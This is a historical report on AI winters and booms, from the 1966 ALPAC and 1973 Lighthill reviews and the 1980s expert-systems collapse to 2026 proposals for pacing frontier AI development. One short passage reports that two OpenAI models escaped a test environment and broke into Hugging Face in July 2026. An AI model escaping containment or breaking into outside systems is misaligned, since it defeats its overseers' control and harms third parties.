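# AI winters, AI booms and the proposal for a long, slow "AI summer"

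## What "AI winter", "AI summer" and slow deployment mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with making machines do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as translating a text, recognising a face or proving a theorem. It became a research field in 1956, and funding for it has risen and fallen repeatedly since. An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI, and interest in it, fall sharply after the field fails to meet expectations. An AI boom is a period in which investment and expectations rise fast. The boom of the 1980s was based on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists. The present boom is based on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that developers adjust by training the networks on data.

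Histories usually list two big AI winters. Grunewald, in *The prospect of an AI winter* (2023), gives the traditional dates as 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. Other accounts extend the second to about 2000, and at least one historian denies that the first happened. These accounts differ partly because nobody has agreed how deep a slump must be to count as a winter. Grunewald suggests counting any fall of half or more in yearly worldwide investment in AI, but concedes that this test is probably too broad, because investment could halve without the result looking much like a winter. Interest can continue when investment falls. After 2000, for example, investment in internet companies crashed while the number of people online kept growing.

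The hype cycle is a related but looser idea, in which expectations of a technology supposedly peak, collapse and then recover to a realistic level. Grunewald saw this pattern in self-driving cars, which had failed to arrive on schedule and had lost much of the public's attention. Yet self-driving car companies raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above their yearly average for the previous decade. He admitted that good data were hard to find, but if he was right, the disappointment with self-driving cars did not lead to a winter.

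### Two opposite summers

People in the field have long used "AI summer" to mean a boom between two AI winters. In March 2023 the phrase took on a nearly opposite meaning in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said society could use the time to benefit from the systems it already had and adapt to them. The letter ended, "Let's enjoy a long AI summer, not rush unprepared into a fall." The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause would not cover all AI research, or the use of products already on the market.

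The clash of meanings bothered even supporters of the idea. The forum post *AI Summer Harvest* suggested adding the word "harvest", since "AI summer" already referred to fast development. It argues that a laboratory gains nothing by enlarging its models faster than the economy can turn them into products, just as a farmer gains nothing by sowing faster than the crop can come in.

This report uses "long AI summer" only for a deliberate period in which society uses existing AI while developers build stronger systems slowly or not at all. It calls any other AI summer an "AI boom". At the end of 2026, AI is in a boom, and a long AI summer has not begun. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and calls this the largest such sale in history.

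### Training, release and adoption

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing the research and training that produce new models, the release of those models to users, or their adoption by firms and institutions, which economists call diffusion. People who argue about a slowdown often have different stages in mind.

Training, release and adoption of AI can each be slow while the other two are fast. For example, a company whose language model is good at legal research could stop training stronger models and sell the current one to every law firm that wants it, so that only training is slow. It could instead train a better model every few months without releasing any of them, while lawyers rush to adopt the old version, so that only release is slow. Or it could train quickly and sell every model immediately, but adoption would be slow because law firms might spend ten years rewriting their procedures before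 they trust it.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, described one policy option in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. A government could require AI companies to spend all their computing power on inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. This would leave none for training frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Customers would notice little except that no newer models appeared.

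Earlier in 2026, the US government slowed the release of AI models that companies had already built. Citing national security, it blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders, according to an AFP report in ARY News, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). Staged release is a milder way to slow release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more people later.

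Electricity is the classic precedent for AI adoption. Princeton CITP's *Why Should the National R&D Strategy Prioritize Diffusion Over Innovation?* notes that factories saw no productivity gains for 40 years after the invention of the dynamo, because the gains required redesigning the whole factory. AI has spread faster than that, though how much faster depends heavily on what is counted. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of American businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the figure from the same survey at 24.6% by early October.

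Other measures of AI adoption are far higher than the Census figures. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compared the Census figures with data from Ramp, a payments company, and with a McKinsey survey. In Ramp's sample, 55.9% of American businesses paid for an AI product in September. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation. These numbers don't contradict each other, because more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, whereas the Census survey represents all employers, most of which are small. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, pointed out that the bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so Census figures from before and after that date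 are not comparable.

According to the Census count, about three in four American businesses had not used AI in a given two-week period, several years into the boom. This gives some support to the harvest argument, since existing systems could be used much more widely. But the count does not measure how much those businesses would gain.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process a little differently. They separate invention (a new language model), innovation (a legal research tool built on it) and diffusion (law firms adopting the tool en masse), as a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explains. Their scheme has no separate stage for the decision to withhold a finished model. A study of slowdowns should treat that decision separately, because a developer or a government can reverse it in a day, whereas reorganising ten thousand law firms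 takes far longer.

### Slowdowns that people choose

An AI winter is involuntary. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s wanted funding to continue, but funders withdrew it because results fell short. Grunewald thinks the poor results mattered most, since even in a weak economy investors would have paid for AI that worked well. Researchers can also run out of ideas, and then extra money helps little.

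A chosen slowdown comes while money and ideas are still plentiful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one on 30 November 2026. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the expensive early stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purposes were to protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects inside the company continued.

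Many cases are less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had then paused some of its work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a pause in model training, while AFP called it a pause in testing. OpenAI chose to stop, but the accident had left it little choice. When a government blocks a release, the delay is a deliberate choice, but the government makes it rather than the company.

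A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to a defined activity, such as training models above a given size. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without halting it. Amodei (2026) insisted on the difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for a slower pace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the distinction also helps to gather signatures, because people can support having the means to slow down without agreeing that it is time to do so. The AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause as one way of pacing, but this report uses a narrower sense that excludes pauses.

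### What would make a slowdown stable

A slowdown is stable if it continues despite competition, does not turn into a funding collapse, and does not end in a sudden jump in capability. A slowdown can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Competition is the obvious threat. The headline of the Axios report refers to the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. Similarly, each AI company may want everyone to slow down and still have reason to speed up if the others slow. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.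 A company may be able to bear such a delay once, but it is much less clear that it could do so every year while rivals were free to carry on.

The funding test matters because a deliberate slowdown could accidentally become a winter. Investors who have paid for ever stronger models may leave if those models stop coming, which could also reduce funding for safety research and useful products. The AI Futures Project's proposals partly address this by letting companies keep earning revenue from existing models.

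The sudden jump comes from an overhang, which is unused capacity, such as chips or methods, that builds up during a slowdown. If the supply of chips doubled every year while developers stopped enlarging their training runs for five years, the first run afterwards could use 32 (2⁵) times the computing power of the last one. Society would have had no time to adjust to the models in between. One commenter under *AI Summer Harvest* also feared that cheaper hardware would by then let hundreds or thousands of groups train powerful systems, where only a handful could before.

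Pacing reduces the problem without removing it. *AI Summer Harvest* endorses a limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which allows growth of about 1.6 times (10^0.2) each year and tenfold growth over five years. Against a 32-fold rise in chips, that leaves room for a jump of about 3.2 times. This estimate holds only if chipmakers keep expanding at the same rate, which they might not do if demand for training fell. It also leaves out improvements in methods. The AI Futures Project warns that even if companies had to devote every chip to customers, they could stockpile training data for later and keep finding more efficient ways to run their models.

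### A timeline, 1956 to December 2026

- 1956: Researchers found the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States.
- 1966: A US committee finds machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and government support for it ends.
- 1973–74: James Lighthill, a British mathematician, publishes a damning report on AI research. Funders in Britain and the United States cut their support.
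- 1974–76: Biologists hold back certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined together from different organisms, while they work out safety rules.
- 1984–87: Researchers warn of an "AI winter" in the middle of the expert-system boom. Three years later the market for specialised AI computers collapses.
- 2000: The dot-com bubble, a surge of investment in internet companies, bursts.
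- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network, wins a leading image-recognition contest with half as many errors as the runner-up. Investment in AI begins a long climb.
- Late 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute proposes a six-month pause and a long AI summer. Six months later The Guardian (2023) reports that the letter, with more than 30,000 signatures, has failed to secure a pause.
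- July 2026: After the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for slower development. Altman agrees, in a statement that The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes.
- 30 November to December 2026: Anthropic postpones its next pretraining run to January at the earliest. OpenAI's leaders respond by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

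### Four questions for every case

These episodes differ too much to judge as a group, but the same questions apply to each. Did training, release or adoption slow down, or only funding? Did anyone choose the slowdown, and if so, who were they and could they make their competitors slow down too?

Amodei's complaint about the 2023 proposal was that nobody had a good answer to what people would do with the extra time. He compared studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are finally worth the extra time.

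And what happened afterwards: did development resume at its old speed, leap ahead, or take a different direction?

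## The ALPAC and Lighthill reports and the disputed winter of the 1970s

Histories usually trace the first AI winter to two critical reviews by outside experts, one of American machine translation in 1966 and one of British AI research in 1973. Funding did disappear in both countries, but the reviews covered only one branch of AI in the United States and the research of one other country. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh denies that the field as a whole had a winter in the 1970s.

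### The ALPAC report on machine translation

During the Cold War the US government paid researchers to write programs that would translate Russian into English, so that it could read Soviet science. In 1963 the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation, which were funding this work, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had once worked on machine translation and become disillusioned, according to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*.

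ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) first considers whether the United States needed more translation, and describes a glut of human translators. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and gave work to about 300 in an average month. All federal translation cost about $13 million a year, while research on machine translation and related subjects had cost about $20 million over a decade. The committee saw no reason to spend so much to mechanise a "small and already economically depressed industry".

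The machines also translated badly. In one study, people who read physics papers in raw machine translation were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After a human editor corrected the machine's output, comprehension was still 13% lower. ALPAC printed four systems' versions of the same Russian article on space biology. One system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics".

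Human editing used up most of the savings from machine translation. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for in-house human translators and $33 for outside contractors. The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

The ALPAC report supported continued government funding for the study of language by computer. It recommended tools for human translators, such as computer-compiled glossaries for particular texts. In trials at a German military agency, translators without such a glossary needed on average 66% more time than those with one. Pierce also proposed that the National Science Foundation spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the scientific study of language with computers. A covering letter from another academy committee explained that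 people feared the report, "read in isolation", might end support for that subject too.

Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, agrees that the translations were poor and did not seem to justify the spending. But he criticises ALPAC for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies, and for ignoring business. He also thinks ALPAC unfairly implied that the field had gone backwards. It compared its samples with much more readable sentences from a 1954 demonstration, but the 1954 program could handle only a small set of sentences chosen for it. Hutchins puts the cost of the American research nearer $12 million to $13 million. The larger total included computer equipment, three conferences and ALPAC's own budget of $59,000.

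### What happened to translation research

After the ALPAC report, the US government gave machine translation little money for about twenty years, but the decline had started earlier. Nelson (1967), in a news report for *Science*, wrote that sponsors had been losing faith and reducing funds for four or five years. Georgetown University, whose system ALPAC singled out for criticism, had received nothing since 1963, according to Hutchins. The spending figures in ALPAC show a less steady decline than either account suggests. Air Force support fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to about $2 million in 1964, and dropped to $680,000 the next year. ALPAC probably sped up cuts that some sponsors had already begun, and made it harder for them to change their minds.

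Some of the work survived. Wayne State University continued its project until 1972. The University of Texas continued until 1975 and restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Georgetown's system kept running at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where between 16 and 20 scientists regularly read its unedited output. A manager there told Nelson that they were satisfied, "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". The service was no cheaper than human translation, but it was much faster. ALPAC gave little weight to scientists who only want to know whether a paper matters, and who may prefer a clumsy translation now to a polished one in three months.

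Peter Toma, who left the Georgetown project in 1962, built a system based largely on its work. That system was a forerunner of Systran, which became a well-known commercial translation program. Research also continued in Europe and Japan. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, describes a revival in the 1980s, mainly around "transfer" systems, which convert the grammatical structure of one language into that of another. Statistical methods came later.

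The American cuts did not stop machine translation research in other countries. Hutchins thinks they mainly hurt the United States, which fell behind in work on multiple languages. For years, he writes, the stigma kept researchers quiet about an interest in machine translation, and as late as 1984 a conference of computational linguists held a panel on when the next ALPAC report might be due.

### Lighthill's review of British AI

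Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of the country's university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The largest groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh wanted the type of American computer that most US researchers used, and the council seems to have worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The council's head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for an outside opinion.

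Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. John McCarthy, one of AI's American founders, pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he spent 39 working days on the survey, at £12.60 a day. He finished in July 1972. The council published the survey the next year, with replies from four other scientists, in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973).

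Lighthill divided AI into three categories, which he labelled A, B and C:

- **A, advanced automation:** replacing people in particular tasks, such as reading typed characters or working out the structure of a molecule.
- **B, the bridge:** building robots that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. Lighthill used "robot" broadly, so that it included programs that played chess or talked about toy blocks.
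- **C, computer models of the brain and nervous system:** testing theories in psychology and neurobiology.

Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling had achieved less than people had hoped but were worth supporting. He rejected the "bridge" research meant to connect them. Its defenders said that it supplied ideas to both fields and made AI a single subject, but he found little evidence that it did either.

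His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets bigger. Suppose every position in a game allows 30 moves. A program that looks four moves ahead must examine 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences, and one that looks eight moves ahead must examine about 656 billion. A computer 1,000 times faster would let a program look only about two moves further.

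Programs did better when people gave them detailed knowledge of the problem. The best chess programs of 1972 played like experienced club amateurs, and Lighthill credited the human skill that had gone into their rules for scoring positions. He praised Dendral, a program that inferred chemical structures from laboratory measurements, for the same reason. But this success counted against the hope of a general method, because progress on chess would do little for chemistry if each new problem needed its own human expertise.

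The best counterexample came from Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose program could hold a conversation about blocks on an imaginary table. The program had restored some researchers' optimism. Lighthill admired the work but noted that a slow conversation about a tabletop required a large computer and very sophisticated programming. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend its methods to much wider subjects.

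Lighthill rightly doubted some of his correspondents, who had told him that machines might have all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s. But he wrongly expected the field to split up within 25 years, as automation moved closer to engineering and brain modelling closer to biology. AI remained a recognised field, and its American researchers founded their own national association in 1979.

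Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, thought Lighthill had misdescribed the work he rejected. In his reply he proposed that B should stand for "basic research". Its aim was to discover the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and he doubted that automation or brain modelling could flourish without it. Much of the dispute is about whether such general principles exist. If they do, the research has a purpose beyond what it supplies to engineers and biologists.

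### Was the review independent?

Lighthill presented his report as a personal and independent view, but Agar shows that the council first gave him a "preliminary steer". Agar also argues that Lighthill was applying his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. For example, according to an obituary Agar cites, Lighthill held back a pioneering 1952 paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. If Agar is right, Lighthill's general view of science considerably influenced his verdict on AI.

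This explanation fits badly with the work of Donald Michie, who led the best-known Edinburgh group. He had linked his projects to industry and helped launch a company that sold software from his department. Agar asks whether Lighthill knew about this and disregarded it.

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh makes the stronger accusation that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Lighthill lent this some support in a 1982 letter, where he said that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". But his later satisfaction does not prove what the council intended in 1971, so Agar's "steer" is the safer description.

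The sources contain more about lost confidence than about lost money. An overview that accompanies the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI, lasting almost a decade, among senior British academics and at the council. Research continued on a smaller scale. The next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982 and led to an AI component in the Alvey Programme, a government computing initiative.

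Lighthill's claim that Edinburgh had flourished also looks doubtful. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973. Agar records that in October 1982 Needham and a colleague recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

### The American limits on military research

American AI depended heavily on one sponsor, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In the 1960s, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA supported well-connected groups without formal competition and did not require them to deliver anything specific.

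During the Vietnam War, Congress came to fear that the military had too much influence over university research. Haigh says Congress passed a law in 1973 to stop ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Other accounts give the date as 1969, when the Mansfield Amendment barred the whole Defense Department from funding research without a direct relationship to a military function. So the pressure began by 1969, even if Congress wrote a separate rule for ARPA later.

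It is hard to blame Lighthill for what happened in America, whether it is dated to 1969 or 1973. He had not yet started his report in 1969, and by Haigh's account American lawmakers in 1973 were worried about the military's power over universities. Haigh thinks it unclear whether the report had any wide effect outside Britain.

Military funding of AI continued under the new rules, but ARPA, which became DARPA, asked for clearer military reasons and attached more conditions to its money. The National Science Foundation funded more of the basic research. This was a serious change for laboratories that had relied on large grants with few conditions, but most universities had never had such grants.

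### Did the field shrink?

Haigh's first evidence against a general winter is the growth of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its growth sped up from about 19% a year before the Lighthill report to about 23% a year after it. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART's growth did not simply reflect the growth of computing.

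Other evidence also suggests that AI grew during the 1970s. The international AI conference of 1977 drew nearly 1,000 registrants. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the decade, after a pause in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age. AI also became a normal part of computer science teaching. In the slides for his talk *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh counts seven textbooks published between 1971 and 1977.

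The membership figures are the best of this evidence, but joining an interest group is much easier than running a laboratory. SIGART's bulletin later divided American AI into a few prominent sites, many smaller ones, and scattered people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. This last group could have accounted for much of the growth in membership without any increase in funding for AI research.

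The conference figure is weaker evidence. Haigh takes it from a history that compares it with the ten pioneers of 1956, so it shows growth over 21 years but not whether attendance rose or fell after 1973. Counting the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books has a different problem, because critics were publishing attacks on the field, and an attack uses the phrase as often as a defence does.

None of these measures tracks funding, which is a problem for Haigh given his own account of ARPA's spending. If ARPA did outspend the rest of the world, a cut at two or three American laboratories could have substantially reduced worldwide funding while the number of researchers kept rising. Grunewald's halving test needs annual funding totals, which Haigh does not provide, and he calls his figures a first step. Funding also varied among the leading laboratories, and Carnegie Mellon University had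 won substantial ARPA money by the 1970s.

Still, a winter also requires a fall in interest, and interest in AI clearly grew. "Winter" fairly describes American machine translation after 1966, and probably British AI after 1973, but not the whole field in the 1970s. Haigh does accept that the later slump, after the expert-systems boom, was a real winter.

He also suggests why people came to believe in the earlier winter. The researchers who felt the American cuts most were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. At the 1977 conference, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky, McCarthy and two generations of Simon's students gave six of the nine invited papers. When such researchers remembered a hard decade, later writers assumed that everyone in AI had experienced one. Online summaries repeated the story until it became standard, though it had little support from professional historians.

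In the 1970s, a few funders were able to slow the AI work that depended on them, while researchers with other sponsors or in other countries carried on. Because much of the field kept growing, the decade cannot show what happens to AI when money and interest disappear everywhere at once.

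## The expert-systems boom of the 1980s and its collapse

In the 1980s, companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems, programs built from specialists' hand-written rules. By 1988 several of the companies selling them had failed, and over the next few years many customers stopped using theirs. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, dates "the real AI winter" from this collapse.

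The most famous expert system was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check its customers' orders. It apparently saved DEC a great deal of money, but it also needed far more maintenance than one would have expected from its small beginnings.

### How XCON worked

DEC let customers choose the parts in their computers. The VAX-11/780 came with a choice of 420 components, a typical order contained about 90 of them, and most orders were unique. Some customers left out an essential part or chose parts that would not work together, so DEC employed technical editors to check each order and write assembly instructions. The editors could not keep up, and several attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed.

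In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered to try a program made of rules. He called it R1, and DEC later called it XCON. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, described how he built it. He spent a few days at DEC learning the job, studied two manuals, and wrote about 250 rules in three months. Each rule had an "if" part and a "then" part. One of them, slightly simplified, went like this:

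*If* the current task is assigning devices to controllers, an unassigned disk drive has two ports, and two controllers of the right type are free, *then* assign the drive to both controllers.

To process an order, the program looked up the components in a database and copied their descriptions into a working memory. It then repeated a cycle in which it found every rule whose "if" part matched the working memory, chose one (preferring the most specific), and carried out its "then" part. This changed the working memory, so different rules matched the next time. When no more rules matched, that part of the job was finished.

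At each step, an average of three rules could apply, and a typical order took about 1,000 steps. Trying every path would have been infeasible because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described. XCON avoided the problem because its rules were detailed enough to pick an acceptable step almost every time, so it rarely had to go back. But that detail made most of the rules useless for anything except configuring DEC's computers.

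The first version could handle only simple orders. McDermott gave it harder ones and asked DEC's specialists to find the mistakes. For each mistake he changed a rule or added new ones. Within five months he had about 750 rules, with twice as many for special cases as for the basic job.

In late 1979 six specialists checked XCON's work on 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC began using the program regularly in January 1980. By then it had taken less than one person-year of work. The often-quoted figure of 480 rules for this first release covers only the rules about configuration. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) gives a total of 772, which includes the general rules the program needed to apply the others.

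### The cost of upkeep

After the test, people at DEC expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right. But between May and December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: errors in the component database, wrong rules, missing rules, orders that someone had entered wrongly, and mistaken complaints. Only the first three were XCON's fault, so roughly a quarter of all orders exposed a real fault.

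Other problems came from how the factories worked. XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But the factories assembled whatever they could from an incomplete order while someone asked the customer about the rest, so they had no use for a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. McDermott and DEC fixed this with about 50 more rules. Planning where the cabinets should stand in the customer's room took another 100 rules.

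DEC set up a team of 12 to maintain a program that one person had largely written in under a year. The team's programmers needed about three months to learn the language in which the rules were written. Stephen Polit, a DEC employee, reported in *R1 And Beyond* that the team needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later trained its own maintainers with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

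The work kept growing because DEC kept changing its products. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, 1987). That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC was writing a successor in a new language. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

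DEC could afford the 59 staff. It said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, while the staff would have cost about $12 million a year even at $200,000 each. The savings figure is DEC's own, but it would have to be greatly exaggerated for the systems to have lost money.

Few companies had a task as large and repetitive as checking DEC's orders. Haigh explains that companies bought software to automate expertise and then found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. At the same assumed cost per specialist, a company that needed only six would have had to save $1.2 million a year just to pay for them. The specialists were also scarce, and the boom had pushed up their wages.

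Research by T. Grandon Gill of Florida Atlantic University complicates this explanation. He used a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems to trace what had happened to the early ones. By 1992, about a third were thriving, but most had fallen into disuse. Their short lives seemed to result mainly from users who never accepted the system, developers who left, trouble moving from development to maintenance, and changes in the company's priorities, rather than from missed technical or economic targets.

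Two of those four causes are still about upkeep. A system that looks worth its cost can become useless within a year or two if the only person who understands its rules takes another job. So upkeep probably did make these systems a bad investment for many buyers, but often because they could not keep the right people rather than because the bills were too high.

Some companies did well by keeping their systems small. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that the chemical company Du Pont had 200 in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. A Du Pont executive said a typical one took a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. If so, the company would hardly have noticed when one went out of date. This approach does not seem to have spread far, at least in Britain, where a later survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that organisations made very little use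 of expert systems.

### Where the money came from

XCON's success persuaded many people that AI was ready for business, but much of the money came from governments worried about Japan. In the early 1980s Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to produce a new type of computer based on AI, including some that people could talk to in ordinary language.

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist behind many of the first expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it already had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He also co-founded three companies in the field, so he stood to gain if people believed him.

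In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on AI, computer chips and faster machines. By 1985 the initiative was paying for 92 projects at 60 institutions. DARPA had promised Congress that the programme would have military uses, and chose a self-driving vehicle as one of the tests. The plan depended on existing methods in expert systems, computer vision and language working on a large scale once computers were fast enough. XCON's history gave some reason to doubt this, since most of its early problems came from missing or wrong knowledge, which a faster computer would not have fixed.

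Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, and the European research programme ESPRIT began in the same period. A group of American companies set up a joint research organisation. It funded Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand. Lenat thought an encyclopedia's worth would take 2,000 person-years, and he hoped the program could then learn the rest by reading.

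Private investors put money into start-ups. Peter Hart, who founded one himself, recalled that a new company seemed to appear every week. Some offered consulting. Others sold expert-system tools, which were software for applying rules that the customer had to supply. Many of the tools were written in Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research. Two companies that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sold expensive workstations, called Lisp machines, with processors designed to run the language.

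It was hard for an outsider to tell which products were any good. *AI memories*, a participant's recollections, describes a 1984 conference at which a man from United Airlines said that an expert system for pricing flights was bringing in more than $100 million a year. The writer assumed the man had misspoken, though others took him seriously. Teknowledge, one of the best-known start-ups, was showing customers a program that chose wine using about 40 rules. Forecasters had predicted a market worth $4 billion, Gill notes, but it turned out to be about a tenth of that.

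### The fall

The companies that sold the tools and machines suffered first. Cutter Information Corp.'s annual market survey, *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), reported that several had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, while others were shrinking or rewriting their products to survive. In those years the Lisp companies realised that very few businesses would ever want their tools.

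Businesses wanted expert systems that would run on the computers they already had, particularly mainframes, which many employees could use at once. Lisp machines did not meet this need, and they were also losing their technical advantage because by 1990 Lisp ran on ordinary computers from IBM, Sun and others. Some programs no longer needed Lisp at all. As early as 1981, McDermott expected replacing XCON's underlying Lisp software to cut the computer time for an average order from about 15 minutes to 1.5 on the same type of DEC machine.

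Cutter Information Corp. estimated that Lisp machines still made up a large part of the hardware in use for expert systems, but that customers had bought most of them before 1989. Its figures for tools were more cheerful:

| Type of tool | 1988 sales ($ million) | 1989 sales ($ million) | 1990 forecast ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
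| Mainframe | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| Lisp-based | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| For one type of problem | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 67.5 | 80.5 | 108.5 |

By this estimate, total sales rose 19% in 1989, after the supposed collapse. The company declared that "the AI winter is over" and expected expert systems to be important to business throughout the 1990s. But it admitted that its methods were unscientific and that it did not trust any single number, and another firm's estimates were about twice as high. The company's earlier forecasts had also been too optimistic. It had expected customers to buy 7,000 mid-sized tools and 400 mainframe tools in 1989, but by its own count they bought about 4,500 and 237.

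The crash of 1987 and 1988 ruined many sellers while their customers were still becoming more confident. Use declined more slowly. Gill's survey shows that customers had given up most of the early systems by 1992. Haigh shows that mentions of both "expert systems" and "artificial intelligence" in books fell steeply during the 1990s. By 2010, writers were mentioning AI less than a third as often as at the peak. These counts track discussion rather than spending, but they show a clear loss of interest.

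In 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, did not think that AI was the next big thing and cut its funding severely. At the end of the year DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle, although related research at Carnegie Mellon continued. General budget cuts also played a part. The Strategic Computing Initiative lasted until 1993, but DARPA shifted its computer research sharply away from AI and towards fast numerical calculation, a change that the $1 billion total does not show. Still, the programme made good progress in speech recognition and paid for a logistics planner that the US military used during the 1991 Gulf War.

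Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without giving the country the lead that Feigenbaum had feared. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s despite the slump elsewhere, and Haigh suspects that historians have paid too much attention to Britain and the United States.

### Why databases survived and expert systems did not

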